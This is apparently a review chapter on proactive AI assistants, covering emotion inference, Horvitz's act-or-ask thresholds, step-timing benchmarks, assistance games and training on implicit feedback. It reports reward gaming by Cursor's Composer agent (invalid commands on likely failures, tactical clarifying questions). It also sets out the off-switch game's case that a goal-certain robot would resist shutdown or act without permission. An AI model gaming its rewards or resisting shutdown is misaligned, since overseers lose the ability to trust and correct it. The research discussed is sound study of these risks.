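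Now suppose the assistant knows that this person frowns 40% of the time when concentrating. The probability of annoyance after a frown falls to 8%, slightly below where it started, so this person's frown isn't evidence of annoyance. For someone who frowns only 1% of the time when concentrating, the same frown makes annoyance 65% likely. Knowing a person's baseline can therefore reverse the conclusion. But the baseline is hard to measure, because the assistant would need to know when the person had been concentrating and when they had been annoyed. It can't learn this from the frowns, so somebody has to label those moments.

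### Who decides what the right answer is

The emotion labels used to test AI models usually come from observers. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the scarcity of emotionally labelled data among the field's main challenges, and labels from the people who felt the emotions are even scarcer.

An extreme case is EmoNet-Face-HQ, a set of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, each rated by four psychology experts for 40 emotions. In the benchmark's original evaluation, general vision-language models did little better than guessing. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser et al., 2026) showed that much of this failure came from the test. One prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that recognised three had to make up the other 22.

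Hallmen and colleagues instead asked eleven models about one emotion at a time and recorded the probability of a "yes". They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the five emotions that the experts agreed on most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. The models' agreement with a single expert averaged 0.553, and all eleven agreed with that expert more closely than a second expert did. But across all 40 emotions, agreement between experts was only 0.202, and it was slightly below chance for interest, which would be especially useful for an assistant to detect. Hallmen and colleagues also state that the ratings record how observers see an expression. No real person posed for the portraits, so there was no felt emotion for the models or the experts to detect.

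*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) directly compares listeners' ratings of emotion with speakers' ratings of their own. The researchers trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated, then tested them on recordings that both listeners and the speakers themselves had rated. The ratings covered valence (from negative to positive) and activation (from calm to excited). They scored the models on a scale where 1 means that two sets of ratings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

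In the spontaneous recordings, people gave monologues of about two minutes and then immediately rated their own feelings. For activation, a model that used their voices scored 0.48 against the onlookers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, two models that used the words scored above 0.6 against the onlookers' ratings and about 0.3 against the speakers'.

The onlookers had also misjudged the speakers' feelings. Their ratings, averaged over each monologue, agreed with the speakers' own at 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation. The models learned from the onlookers' ratings, including their mistakes. A better model trained on the same labels would match the onlookers more closely and score higher on the test, but it wouldn't necessarily match the speakers any better.

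The voice model did much better on a set of acted conversations, scoring 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence against the speakers' own ratings. Acting probably made the emotions easier to hear. These speakers had also rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they were judging partly as onlookers. Product tests on acted speech could therefore greatly overstate how well an assistant will perform at home.

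In one encouraging exception, El-Tawil and colleagues found that a language model's scores for valence rose to 0.8 on the monologues and 0.7 on the acted conversations when speakers talked about things that seemed to matter most to them personally. The same model had judged what mattered, and the researchers checked a tenth of its judgments for obvious errors, so this result needs confirmation. It makes sense that people often put their feelings into words when they talk about something important, but someone frowning silently at a spreadsheet gives the model no words to use.

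Tests on spontaneous faces can produce high scores too. *Contrastive Language-Image Learning with Augmented Textual Prompts for 3D/4D FER* (2025) reports 92.58% accuracy on recordings of 41 people reacting naturally, and 86.07% when the researchers trained the model on a different collection of faces. The second test used only two of the tasks people did on camera. *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025), which tested another model in the same way, links these tasks to happiness and disgust. Those two are presumably much easier to tell apart than annoyance and concentration. The labels are also based on the emotion each task was meant to produce, which may differ from what the person felt.

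### Whose faces and words get misread

Evidence that expressions are universal goes back to Paul Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea, where he asked Fore people to show how their faces would look in various situations. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reports that American viewers recognised these poses with high accuracy. Barrett and colleagues give more mixed figures. Choosing from six emotions, Americans picked the intended one 73% of the time for happiness, 51% for anger, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear, the last being close to chance. In later research, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear.

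Smaller social differences also matter. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked the emotions they had expressed. Strangers and language models then tried to identify those emotions. The researchers used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a reader finds every emotion the writer marked and adds no others. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and strangers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The language models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.40, and telling them the writer's age, gender and race helped only slightly. The study used written posts rather than faces, but it is one of the few tests that compare readers' judgments with what the people themselves said they had expressed.

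The tests reveal little about how well models read disabled or autistic people. Generated portraits can't show how well a model reads someone with facial paralysis, and Li and colleagues recruited people by age, gender and race, so their results don't separate out autistic authors. There are good reasons to expect more mistakes with disabled and autistic people. Barrett and colleagues note that some people lack certain facial muscles, and that studies of people blind from birth offer at best weak evidence that they make the expected facial expressions when they feel an emotion. A model that is right on average can still misread the same person every day, because that person's face consistently works the same way. A personal baseline would help these people most, provided that they can tell the assistant what they were feeling.

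### What a pulse can show

A watch can measure heart rate, and electrodes on the skin can measure skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. These bodily signals seem more objective because measuring them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but both respond to arousal, meaning how activated the body is. Excitement, fear and running can all raise arousal, so a rise in either signal doesn't by itself identify an emotion.

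A motion sensor can help rule out the bus, but it can't separate excitement from fear. The two differ in whether the experience is pleasant and in what the person thinks is happening, and neither can be read from a pulse. If the mortgage customer's heart rate jumps, they may have seen the $12,000, found the mistake, or received a message from a friend.

Even the link between arousal and particular emotions is loose. Barrett and colleagues report that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that it also rises during other emotions. Pooled results from hundreds of experiments show no reliable bodily pattern for any one emotion. Individual studies often find such patterns, but others fail to reproduce them, even with the same methods and similar people. Better sensors might change this, since Barrett and colleagues allow that current measurements may be too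 crude. For now, measuring a person's pulse as well as detecting a frown gives the assistant some evidence that something has affected them, but not what it was.

### Asking, waiting or leaving emotion out

The research on faces and voices shows what each remedy for an assistant relies on, though it doesn't test the remedies. The most direct remedy is to ask. The assistant could ask the mortgage customer whether they are frustrated, but some people have trouble putting emotions into words, and others will think it's none of the assistant's business. "Is $12,000 more than you expected?" is a better question, because the assistant can find the mistake directly from the answer. Satori, the headset assistant described earlier, similarly asks its wearer to confirm the task.

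A developer could also use the signal only to decide when to ask a question. The assistant wouldn't store a label or change its help, so if it misread a frown, the person would get an unnecessary question but wouldn't lose an explanation they needed. This works only if people frown more when they would welcome a question than when they wouldn't. In the example with invented numbers, someone who frowns is probably concentrating, so it may be better for the assistant to wait until the frown passes before asking.

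Leaving emotion out would work best here. The cells apply a 6% rate to each of 300 monthly payments, a common mistake that software can detect without a camera. The assistant could point it out whether the person was annoyed, concentrating or calm. This also avoids collecting facial data and using emotion recognition, which the law restricts in some places. However, the assistant will miss distress that doesn't affect the task, for example if someone has entered every number correctly and just realised that they can't afford the house. A webcam might not reveal this either, since a worried person doesn't reliably look worried, but the assistant could still respond if the person mentioned it.

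## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

When the coffee drinker paused and looked at the water tank, the probability that they wanted the next instruction rose to 0.51, making that the most likely explanation. Whether the assistant should speak also depends on how much the person would gain from help they wanted and how much they would mind unwanted help.

### A threshold for speaking

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), turned this into a rule. The person either wants the help or doesn't, and the assistant either gives it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a value to the person. The assistant should act only if acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing. (An expected value is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.)

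Only two differences between these values matter. Let b be how much better off the person is with wanted help than without it, and let c be how much worse off they are with unwanted help than with silence. If silence counts as 0 and p is the probability that the person wants help, then:

value of acting = p · b − (1 − p) · c

Acting and silence are equally good when p · b = (1 − p) · c. Solving this for p gives the threshold:

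p* = c / (b + c)

Suppose b is 1 and c is 3, so an unwanted instruction does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good. The threshold is then 0.75. At a probability of 0.51, giving the instruction has an expected value of 0.51 − 0.49 × 3 = −0.96, so the assistant should not give it.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If c were 1, the threshold would be 0.5 and the assistant would speak. Two products with the same camera and the same inference could therefore behave quite differently because their developers guessed differently about how much people mind being interrupted. As noted earlier, recordings of someone making coffee alone can't show which guess is right.

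The threshold for acting also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. Missing help matters more when they are in a hurry, so the threshold falls. The threshold should also be much lower for some kinds of help. If a warning about a hot steam pipe has a value of 20 to someone about to touch it and -3 otherwise, the assistant should give it whenever the probability that they are about to touch it is above 0.13.

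Horvitz used the rule in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on its estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Users could set the values of the outcomes or just the thresholds. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week, which was less helpful than a correct guess but easier to correct than a wrong one. The paper explains the design but doesn't report testing whether users found LookOut's interruptions better judged.

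### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant can ask "Do you want the next step?" at a cost of 0.2, whatever the answer. If the person answers reliably, they get the instruction when they want it and silence when they don't. The value of asking is then:

p · b − q

Here q is the cost of the question. At 0.51 this comes to 0.31, which beats both silence at 0 and speaking at −0.96.

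Asking is better than staying silent when p is above q/b, which is 0.2 in this example, and better than acting when p is below 1 − q/c, which is about 0.93. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between these two values, instead of switching from silence to action at the single threshold of 0.75.

Asking is much less useful when the answers are unreliable. If one in five people who don't want help say yes anyway, perhaps to be polite, the value of asking falls from 0.31 to about 0.02.

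The assistant can also wait. A second after the pause, the coffee drinker reached back to the tank and the probability fell to 0.28. A question was then worth only 0.08, so an assistant that had waited would have had little reason to say anything. But help loses value as it gets later. Horvitz measured how long several users read a message before opening their calendar. Longer messages took them longer, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. Bad timing was the problem with the early version of the gaze-aware reading assistant.

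### Actions the assistant can't undo

An assistant needs more confidence to send an email than to offer a suggestion, because the user can't take back an email. In the earlier example, an agent noticed that a writer hadn't billed for an article and drafted an invoice. Suppose that sending a wanted invoice has a value of 1, and that sending one to a friend for a piece written as a favour has a value of −50. Sending the invoice without asking is then better than doing nothing only if the probability that it is wanted is above 0.98, and better than asking only if that probability is above 0.996. An unwanted draft might have a value of only −0.1, since the writer can delete it, so preparing one makes sense at any probability above 0.09.

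No assistant described so far has confidence scores accurate enough to separate 0.98 from 0.996. The General User Model's scores, for example, were far too low in its five-day study. For actions like these, requiring confirmation every time is safer than relying on a threshold. Muse requires it for emails and purchases.

But a person may tire of repeated questions. Suppose q rises by 0.2 with each question in a morning. At a probability of 0.51, the first question is worth 0.31, the second 0.11 and the third −0.09, so the assistant should stop asking after two. As q rises, the range of probabilities in which asking is worthwhile narrows from both ends, and it disappears when q reaches bc/(b + c), which is 0.75 here. The assistant must then choose between acting and staying silent, as it would if it couldn't ask.

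Even this calculation underestimates the harm of asking questions, because it counts only each question's immediate effect on the user. Someone who has dismissed ten confirmations may approve the eleventh without reading it, even if it is the one for the invoice.

### Moving on to the next step

An assistant that guides someone through a recipe has a narrower decision to make, because it knows the task and the next instruction and only has to judge when the person has finished the current step. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could do this.

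The researchers used recordings of people wearing a mixed-reality headset while they made coffee or mocktails, replaced a hard drive, bound a notebook or did other practical tasks. The headset's assistant had waited for the person to say something like "next step" before moving on. The researchers wanted to know how much time a model could have saved by moving on without being told, and how often it would have done so too early.

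Two of the researchers watched the recordings and marked when the objects were in the state the instruction called for. This was easier to judge than whether a person had finished, since people linger, nudge a cup after placing it, or do two things at once. Some cases were still unclear. For example, the researchers couldn't tell from the video when mint was crushed enough, so they relied on when the person stopped. They excluded steps that began from a mistake, were interrupted or couldn't be seen properly, which left 1,179 sub-steps lasting from 3 seconds to almost 8 minutes.

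The researchers tried three ways of querying a model:

- At a fixed rate, they asked it every second whether the person had probably finished. This took 32,304 queries for each combination of model and prompt.
- With a single query, they asked it at the start how long the sub-step would take.
- With self-scheduled checks, they also asked for an estimate at the start. When that time was up, they gave the model a current image, the conversation so far and a record of when the person had been reading the instructions. The model then either answered that the step was complete or estimated how much longer it would take.

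They tested five models and varied what the fixed-rate prompts contained, from a transcript alone to video of the last ten seconds. They also compared the models with a baseline that needs no AI. It waits for the time an expert needed for the same sub-step plus a fixed number of seconds, then moves on.

The two most important measures are the share of sub-steps with a false intervention and the share of the possible time saved. A false intervention is one where the assistant would have moved on while the objects weren't in the right state. If the objects were ready 10 seconds before the person asked for the next step, and the model would have moved on 8.5 seconds before the request, it saved 85% of the possible time.

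| When the assistant moves on | Correct answers per query | Possible time saved | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video every second | 82.6% | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, self-scheduled checks | – | 31.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, image every second | 78.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.1, image every second | 77.0% | 32.6% | 37.4% |
| Expert's time | – | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Expert's time plus 10 seconds | – | 23.6% | 18.7% |
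| Expert's time plus 20 seconds | – | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Gemini saved the most time with video, but it would have moved on too early in almost half of all sub-steps. With self-scheduled checks, it would have done so in about one in nine and still saved almost a third of the possible time. The timing baseline had to wait 20 seconds longer than the expert to get false interventions down to a similar level, and then it saved only 19.7%. So Gemini was using real evidence about the person's progress. Most of the other combinations did no better than the baseline. (The baseline does need an expert demonstration of every step, which a recipe app could provide but an assistant for everyday life could not.)

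Per-query accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model decides when to intervene. When given images, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 differed by only one percentage point in accuracy and saved the same amount of time, but GPT-5.1 produced nearly twice as many false interventions. Gemini with video had the highest accuracy of all, yet it interrupted wrongly in 47.9% of sub-steps.

Per-query accuracy is misleading because the assistant acts on the first "yes". Suppose a step takes 30 seconds, the model is queried every second, and it wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of the queries before the step is complete. If the errors were independent, the chance of no false "yes" in all 30 queries would be only 21%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but the model would still be much worse at timing than its 95% accuracy suggests. The measure also rewards inaction. Based on the reported figures,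 a model that always answered "no" would have been right on at least 73% of queries without saving any time. Waiting for two or three "yes" answers in a row can reduce false interventions, though it may also save less time.

Horvitz's rule gives a rough score for these results if the average possible saving on a sub-step counts as 1. If a false intervention counts as a loss of 3, as in the coffee example, Gemini with video scores 0.453 − 3 × 0.479, or about −0.98 per sub-step. With self-scheduled checks it scores about −0.01, no better than waiting to be told. If the loss is only 1, the self-scheduled version is clearly worth having. Nobody has measured the real loss, and it probably varies a lot. Hearing the next instruction too soon may be a minor nuisance when filling a water tank, but could ruin a drink or confuse someone about which screw to remove.

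Andrist and colleagues tested the models offline, on recordings of people who had used a different assistant. Nobody heard the false interventions, so the test can't show whether people would have ignored them, been confused or switched the assistant off. In measuring time saved, the researchers also assumed that people would have been ready to go on as soon as the objects were. They argue that a live trial would have been premature because frustration with so many errors would have hidden any other effects. They left out slower reasoning models and didn't count the time a model takes to answer. For a real product, they suggest that the assistant move on only when several signs agree, such as the image, the elapsed time and the absence of speech, and otherwise perhaps ask "are you ready?"

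Newer systems choose more carefully when to check. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses head movements and changes in the camera image to pick out moments when someone wearing smart glasses may need help. It then compares each prediction with its earlier ones, so a single error is less likely to trigger it. The paper reports up to 2.29 times the timing accuracy of the systems it was compared with, though this ratio doesn't measure how often a wearer would hear something at the wrong time. Of the 20 people who tried the system, 90% found it useful.

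### Staying silent for most of the day

When the user isn't following a recipe, an assistant has no list of steps, and most moments call for no help. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents EgoServe, a benchmark for this situation. It contains about 128 hours of first-person video, including five days in the lives of three people, with more than 3,000 moments marked as suitable for help. The system being tested receives the video in short clips and must decide at each one whether to speak.

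The help falls into ten categories, which differ in how much the assistant has to remember. A safety alert, such as one for someone scrubbing a knife with bare hands, needs only the current scene. A reminder about an unfinished task may depend on something that happened an hour ago, and advice about a habit may depend on several days of observation. An intervention counts as correct only if it belongs to the right category and comes within 10 or 60 seconds of the marked moment, depending on the video.

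Gong and colleagues' own system, EgoMemo, keeps written summaries of past events at three levels of detail, a network of people and objects, and an archive of images. It had an F1 score of 8.0 out of 100, a measure that falls with both needless interventions and missed moments. GPT-5-mini, which makes EgoMemo's decisions, scored 4.7 without the memory. The improvement was largest for help that depends on the past. For connecting the present with events from earlier sessions, the score rose from 0 to 4.9.

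All of these scores are very low, but they don't measure how annoying the systems would be. An F1 of 8 could come from a system that is right in one of every five interventions and catches one in twenty suitable moments, or from one that is right in one of every twenty and catches one in five. With b at 1 and c at 3, the first system does much less harm than the second, which speaks 16 times as often. EgoServe penalises needless interruptions only through F1 and doesn't separately measure whether a system stays silent when it should.

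The benchmark's answers also have a weakness, since the people in the videos didn't say when they would have liked help. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed most of the moments from existing descriptions of the videos, and human reviewers then checked them. In one example, EgoMemo detects on the second day that someone keeps holding up a phone to record, and suggests a way to streamline this. The pattern may be real, but the video can't show whether that person wanted the suggestion.

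### Offers that are easy to ignore

Developers can make unprompted help more worthwhile by improving inference or by reducing the harm of a wrong guess. If an unwanted spoken instruction carries a penalty of 3 and an unwanted icon at the edge of the wearer's view carries a penalty of 0.3, switching to the icon lowers the threshold for acting from 0.75 to 0.23, assuming the icon is as useful as the instruction when help is wanted.

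In *Sensible Agent*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) built a headset assistant that adapts how it makes offers, and how the wearer can reply, to the situation. It can make an offer as an icon, a yes-or-no question or a choice of three options, and can present it visually, aloud or both. The wearer can reply by nodding, tilting their head, making a hand gesture, looking at an option or saying "uh-huh". For example, the assistant might avoid speech in a quiet museum and hand gestures when someone is cooking.

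To learn what people prefer, the researchers showed 40 people scenes from everyday activities and collected 960 responses. People chose multiple choice most often overall (42%), and half chose it in unfamiliar situations. Under time pressure, people more often chose a yes-or-no question (48%), and many chose an icon when others were present (40%). Participants found some proactive help useful in almost every scene, but the researchers had asked them to describe the help they would want, so this is weak evidence of how often people want any.

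Ten people then tried both the prototype and an assistant that they had to ask aloud. They rated the mental demand at 21.1 out of 100 with the prototype and 65.0 with the voice assistant. They also preferred the prototype, by 6.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. The prototype was slower, however, taking 28.5 seconds per interaction against 16.4, because people had to look at the offer before responding. One participant needed three seconds to work out what an icon meant. Five found that reading the options conflicted with selecting them by gaze (the Midas touch problem), and sometimes looked away to avoid choosing one by accident.

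In Lee and colleagues' study, participants tapped the headset when they were ready, and an experimenter then triggered the assistant. The study therefore shows that people like a low-effort offer at a moment they have chosen, but it didn't test when an assistant should make one. An assistant that chose the moment itself would sometimes choose badly, and an icon might make those offers easier to tolerate.

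The prototype shows icons only when the assistant is very confident and little is at stake. Horvitz's rule suggests using them at lower confidence too, because they are easy to ignore. The main limit is that icons are no longer easy to ignore when they fill the screen.

### Rewarding the assistant by a goal only the person knows

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time and takes the probability and the downsides of each choice as given. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the whole interaction as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what each of them does and on a set of numbers, θ, describing what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot scores well only if the person gets what they want, so if it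 learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for them rather than for itself.

In this game, asking, waiting and watching are worthwhile whenever the information they bring improves later reward, so they need no special rules. The person also has a reason to act informatively, unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching.

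Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The person can make two items, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. From that choice, a robot with no prior information about their preferences would infer that they probably like paperclips much better and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50.

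This works only if both sides understand what the signal means. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) addresses the same problem and, like earlier work, assumes that both the person and the assistant know what the assistant believed at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides efficient methods for learning to cooperate over repeated interactions, but the person has to follow a prescribed method too. Someone wearing smart glasses while making coffee has no such method, usually doesn't know what the assistant currently suspects, and may not be trying to communicate at all.

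### Why uncertainty gives a reason to defer

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, the robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

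Suppose again that the action is worth 1 with a probability of 0.51 and −3 otherwise. Acting straight away is worth −0.96 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 0.51 on average if the person knows which case it is, allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. This is the same calculation as for the assistant's question, with the penalty for asking set to zero.

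Proposing is still better than acting when the robot is fairly confident. At a probability of 0.9, acting is worth 0.6 and proposing is worth 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

But people sometimes decide wrongly. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, proposing the action is still better at a probability of 0.9, but above about 0.92 the robot calculates that it is better to go ahead without permission. A robot that is certain of the goal has a reason to defer only if the person never makes a mistake.

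A serious objection is that the calculation uses the assistant's own probability, so a faulty model of the user's behaviour can both produce a wrong guess and remove the assistant's reason to check it. For example, the assistant might mistake the coffee drinker's habitual pauses for a wish for help. After five pauses, it puts the probability that the drinker wants an instruction at 0.95. That is above the 0.93 at which it stops asking, so it speaks. If it allowed for the habit, the probability would be about 0.37 and speaking would be worth −1.5.

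A person's objection may not correct the assistant. If the assistant is nearly certain that someone wants an instruction and they wave it away, its model may treat the gesture as a slip. Adding uncertainty to the model helps only if the uncertainty covers the model's actual error, such as a goal missing from its list of possible goals.

Besides relying on this argument, developers can make a mute button work whatever the assistant has inferred, and require the assistant to ask permission for certain actions however confident it is. These rules will sometimes stop the assistant when it is right, but they still work when its model of the person is wrong.

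### A working assistance game

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, but real houses are structured enough that an observer can guess much of the plan from a half-built wall.

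Each correct block earns both players a point, and each wrong one loses a point. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

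The AssistanceZero method separates prediction from choosing actions. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves before choosing its next move, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

The method needs a model of how people build, and the researchers compared eight. Two assumed that people act almost optimally, one of them following roughly Boltzmann rationality. These two predicted real players' moves badly and built far faster than people do. The model the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. With this simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper placed about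 3%.

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it treated the correction as evidence about the whole plan, as it should under the theory, and removed the remaining extra blocks.

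The game makes this decision easier. With one point gained or lost per block, Horvitz's threshold is 0.5, so the assistant can act on fairly weak evidence. Players can break any wrong block, their goal doesn't change, and the reward includes no penalty for distracting them. The assistant also can't ask questions, because it can only move, place a block, break one or wait.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way. A simulated user would have a hidden task, and a second model would judge whether the assistant had completed it by the end of the conversation. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But it would learn from the simulated users when to ask, so if they never got tired of questions, it would ask real people too many.

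## Training assistants on people's unspoken reactions

Unlike most simulated users, real people get tired of questions, and they often show it by sighing, frowning or ignoring the assistant. These reactions are implicit feedback, because people don't intend them as an evaluation. Developers want to train on them because deliberate ratings are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, and research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied.

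The training repeats four steps. The assistant intervenes, software records the person's reaction, a rule or a model turns the reaction into a score, and a training update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, is a simple example. It predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a single press of the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the scoring with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Under Horvitz's rule, these scores mean that training favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold applies to the chance that the programmer presses Tab, whereas Horvitz's applies to the chance that the person wants help.

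Cursor's actual scoring is more complicated. The model trained with it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a good suggestion, the system therefore counts it as rejected and trains the model not to make it.

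### Learning from faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to get a machine to learn from people's facial reactions. They recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers could assume that the participants wanted it to do well. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, not that a machine might learn from them.

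A neural network then learned to predict the points from movements of the face and head, without seeing the taxi. To find out how much information the faces contained, six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Five did better than chance on average, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

The network also did better than chance. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimate of what each object was worth, and in nine sessions it scored higher than a taxi driving at random would. After the researchers pooled all the participants' reactions, an adapted version of the network ranked eight recordings of a robot sorting rubbish in roughly the right order.

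Faces can therefore carry some information about how well a machine is doing, but doing better than chance is a weak standard. The participants also had nothing to do except watch the machine, whereas someone who frowns while using an assistant may be frowning about something else. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a system would have to work out whether a reaction was about it at all, and that a smile can mean frustration.

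### Learning from gaze and mouse movements

Chang and colleagues tested whether gaze and mouse movements could improve language models. They had 59 crowd workers question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia while a webcam tracked their eyes and the website logged their mouse movements. In 695 comparisons, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one.

The researchers then built reward models, programs that predict which answer people will prefer. A model that used only the text was right about 55% of the time, while one that also used gaze and mouse data was right 64% of the time. However, the researchers had picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. When they included every measurement, accuracy was 61%.

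Most of these measurements describe how long people spent on an answer and how far they read. The mouse was especially informative for long answers, because people had to move it into the text box to scroll.

Chang and colleagues next trained eight small language models to produce answers that each reward model scored highly. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10. The average improvement was 0.12 with the text-only reward model, 0.35 with mouse data and 0.19 with both mouse and gaze data. Adding gaze data made the reward model slightly more accurate but roughly halved the improvement from training with that model. The researchers suspect that the reward model had fitted noise in the webcam data.

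Other researchers use a model to predict people's gaze from the text, instead of recording it with a camera. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, gave a reward model such predictions and reported accuracy gains of over 10%. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, spread the predicted reading time over neighbouring words, since people take in some text on either side of where they look. This raised accuracy from 68.4% to 74.7% in one set-up, but only from 70.3% to 71.9% in another.

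Predicted gaze may help a reward model by indicating which words readers usually dwell on. But it depends only on the text, so it contains no information about how a particular reader reacted. Gains from predicted gaze are therefore not evidence that recording a user's eye movements would help.

### Learning from what people do next

A person's next message is often more informative than their gaze. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies with a full sentence, and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Without needing anyone to rate the answer, the training method shows the model this objection and measures how it changes the probability of each word in the original answer. Training reinforces the words that become more probable, and the extra words should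 become less likely.

Recognising feedback in ordinary conversation is harder. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in more than 100 real conversations and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was rare, and some of it came from people who had persuaded a chatbot to break its safety rules.

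Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, and trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. In one case, taking the complaint into account raised the smaller model's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86. On a test of longer, harder questions, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the model's score of 26.0 before any training. This may be because the harder questions were already clear, and training a model to infer unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely.

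Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, which the company calls a noisy signal, and can release a new version every five hours. The reported gains are modest. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to avoid low scores without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor spotted this through monitoring and changed the scoring. Someone reading a single conversation might have missed it, since a clarifying question usually looks like good behaviour.

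### Rewarding errors that nobody notices

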